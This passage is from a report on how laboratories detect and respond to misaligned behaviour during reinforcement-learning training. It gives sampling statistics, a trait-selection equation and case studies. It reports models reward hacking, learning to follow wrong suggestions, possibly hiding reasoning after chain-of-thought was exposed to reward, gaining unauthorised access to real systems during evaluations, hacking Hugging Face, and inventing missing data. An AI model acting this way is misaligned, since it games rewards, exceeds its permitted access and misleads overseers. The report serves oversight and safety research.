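| 300 | 1 | 26% | 95% |
| 630 | 3 | 2.6% | 95% |
| 1,200 | 7 | 0.025% | 95% |

About 630 transcripts are enough for a single check. But over 100 checks of a behaviour that stays at 0.1%, the 630-transcript rule has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm, compared with 2.5% for the rule that uses 1,200. The difficulty with using 1,200 is reading them all, especially when each transcript records hours of tool use. Training can easily supply that many. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training produced 8,192 answers per batch, so 1,200 would have been about 15% of one batch.

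These figures assume that the reader makes no mistakes. If the reader wrongly flags 1% of clean transcripts, the flagged share is about 1.1% before the change in behaviour and 2.0% after it, and a single check with the same error rates as the second row needs roughly 2,400 transcripts.

Sampling each environment separately can require far fewer transcripts. Suppose a run has 100 equally common environments and the behaviour occurs in only one of them, where it rises from 10% to 100% of transcripts. The overall rate still goes from 0.1% to 1%. Two transcripts from each environment, 200 in all, would always reveal the change, because both from the faulty environment would show the behaviour. At the old rate, both would show it only 1% of the time.

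Noticing the behaviour at 1% can leave time to act, since a hack in Geodesic's toy model grows slowly while it is rare.

### Why a trait becomes more common

Developers can't tell from a rising count alone why a behaviour is becoming more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research reports verifying it across RL pipelines and models. The framework is meant to identify which pressures make misaligned traits spread, so that developers can remove the cause.

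Most discussion of these pressures has been qualitative. In Redwood Research's behavioural selection model, for example, training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the behaviour it produces leads to the pattern being reinforced. The outcome also depends on the starting tendencies of the model being trained.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked separately on a similar problem and arrived at an equation from evolutionary biology. Give each answer a trait score $s$, and let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average trait level $T$ then changes by

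$$\Delta T=\text{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The first term, selection, is positive when the update makes answers with the trait more likely. The second, transmission, measures changes in the same answer's score. It is zero for traits a reader can judge from the text alone, but may matter for traits measured inside the network. Suppose 10% of answers flatter the user and an update makes each of them 1.2 times as likely. The covariance is 0.12 − 0.10, or 0.02, so the share of flattering answers rises to 12%.

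The researchers tested this on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. It answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with an answer suggested by another person, and it earned reward only for correct answers. Each run had 100 updates, and for each update the model answered 16 questions eight times each. Every five updates, they used the same 512 questions to measure how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested it than when the prompt suggested a different wrong answer.

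When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Estimates from the equation closely matched the measured change. The answer checker was accurate, but copying the suggestion earned more reward than guessing, so the models learned a bad habit from the training questions.

The equation holds for any update by definition, so the close match shows only that Soubki and colleagues could estimate its terms from samples. It does not show that they could forecast a change, because $\omega$ requires the probabilities after the update. Each test answer was also a single letter, whereas for a long transcript $\omega$ would be as noisy as the whole-answer importance weights used to correct stale samples. A trait present in 0.1% of answers would appear only about once in 1,000 answers, too rarely to estimate the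 covariance reliably.

### Three days of lost training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the clearest public case of a laboratory acting on a behavioural change during training. In February 2026, the company rolled back three days of RL on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

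Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the model learned these habits, and changed the environments to keep them from returning. A rollback alone would have left the incentive for them in place, as it did in Dong and colleagues' runs.

The habits apparently took at most three days to develop. Anthropic does not give the total length of the run, and three days would be 3% of a 100-day run but 30% of a ten-day one. It also does not give the rate of the behaviour at each step, so either habit could have grown steadily over that time.

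The causes of these behaviours are clearer than their timing. The disclaimers exploited a flawed reward. Anthropic attributes the notes to the model generalising from environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer. Neither explanation involves a faulty optimiser, but Anthropic published no optimiser statistics that could rule one out as a contributing cause.

Anthropic had been building tools to monitor such behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it detected the model's reward hacking only late in training. By spring 2026, the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some unwanted behaviour may have looked sudden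 only because an earlier warning was dismissed.

### An error that went unnoticed across three models

The April freeze also followed the discovery that some runs had trained on the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic tries to keep this text from affecting the reward, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its 7 April report on Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near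 the end of training.

Redwood Research argues that checking 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of inputs contained the reasoning and the checker knew to look for it, the chance of finding at least one was 99.98%. For the smaller error, the chance was below 1%. Another test is to change only the reasoning in a transcript and see whether the reward changes, which doesn't depend in the same way on which inputs happen to be sampled. Redwood Research suggests running this test automatically on many transcripts.

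In this case the discovery was sudden, but the fault had lasted through the training of several models. Anthropic traced it to misconfigured software. Nobody has shown that it caused an abrupt or even a large change in behaviour. Ryan, of Redwood Research, guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that these accidents are not the main reason.

The error still weakens the evidence from transcripts. If training taught a model to leave its intentions out of its reasoning, even a reader of every transcript would find fewer signs of hacking. Anthropic also monitored Mythos Preview's internal activations on a large scale across RL transcripts, and this check depends less on what the model writes.

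### Pauses after incidents in testing

Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some RL in response to models' behaviour in tests. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during external security evaluations. It then paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape them. The company adapted the classifier for training to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. By 31 August most RL had resumed, though some environments still awaited manual review or a newer classifier.

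Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in RL after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and to pause the activity automatically if staff could not resolve the alert in that time. OpenAI and Anthropic both named their RL environments as a source of the problem.

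An incident in a test can't show when in training a model's behaviour changed, because the model may have been willing to attack outside systems long before a test gave it the opportunity. Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed. The severe behaviour of Hacker Opus makes this plausible, but that model was deliberately trained on hackable tasks. The evaluations were also at fault, because Anthropic's models had been told that they had no internet access when they did, which may have led them to treat real systems as simulated.

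OpenAI now tracks the number of misalignment flags across training steps to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Plotting this number could show whether a change was sudden, but published cases usually lack such a plot. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's model used 'jailbreak-like instructions' to ignore constraints* describes six cases that OpenAI disclosed from training and evaluation. In one, a model in training told itself to invent missing data. A single transcript shows that this happened, but not how often or whether it had become more common.

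Outside evaluators could settle some of these questions if they had the records. Apollo Research is to assess, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers' intentions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said in December 2026 that OpenAI had taken the evaluation's full scope to be part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, and that evaluators had the company's largest RL run, its transcripts and its monitors, and could ask for more. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused. Records from one run could show whether a trait grew during that run, but tracing a trait present at the start would require records from earlier training.
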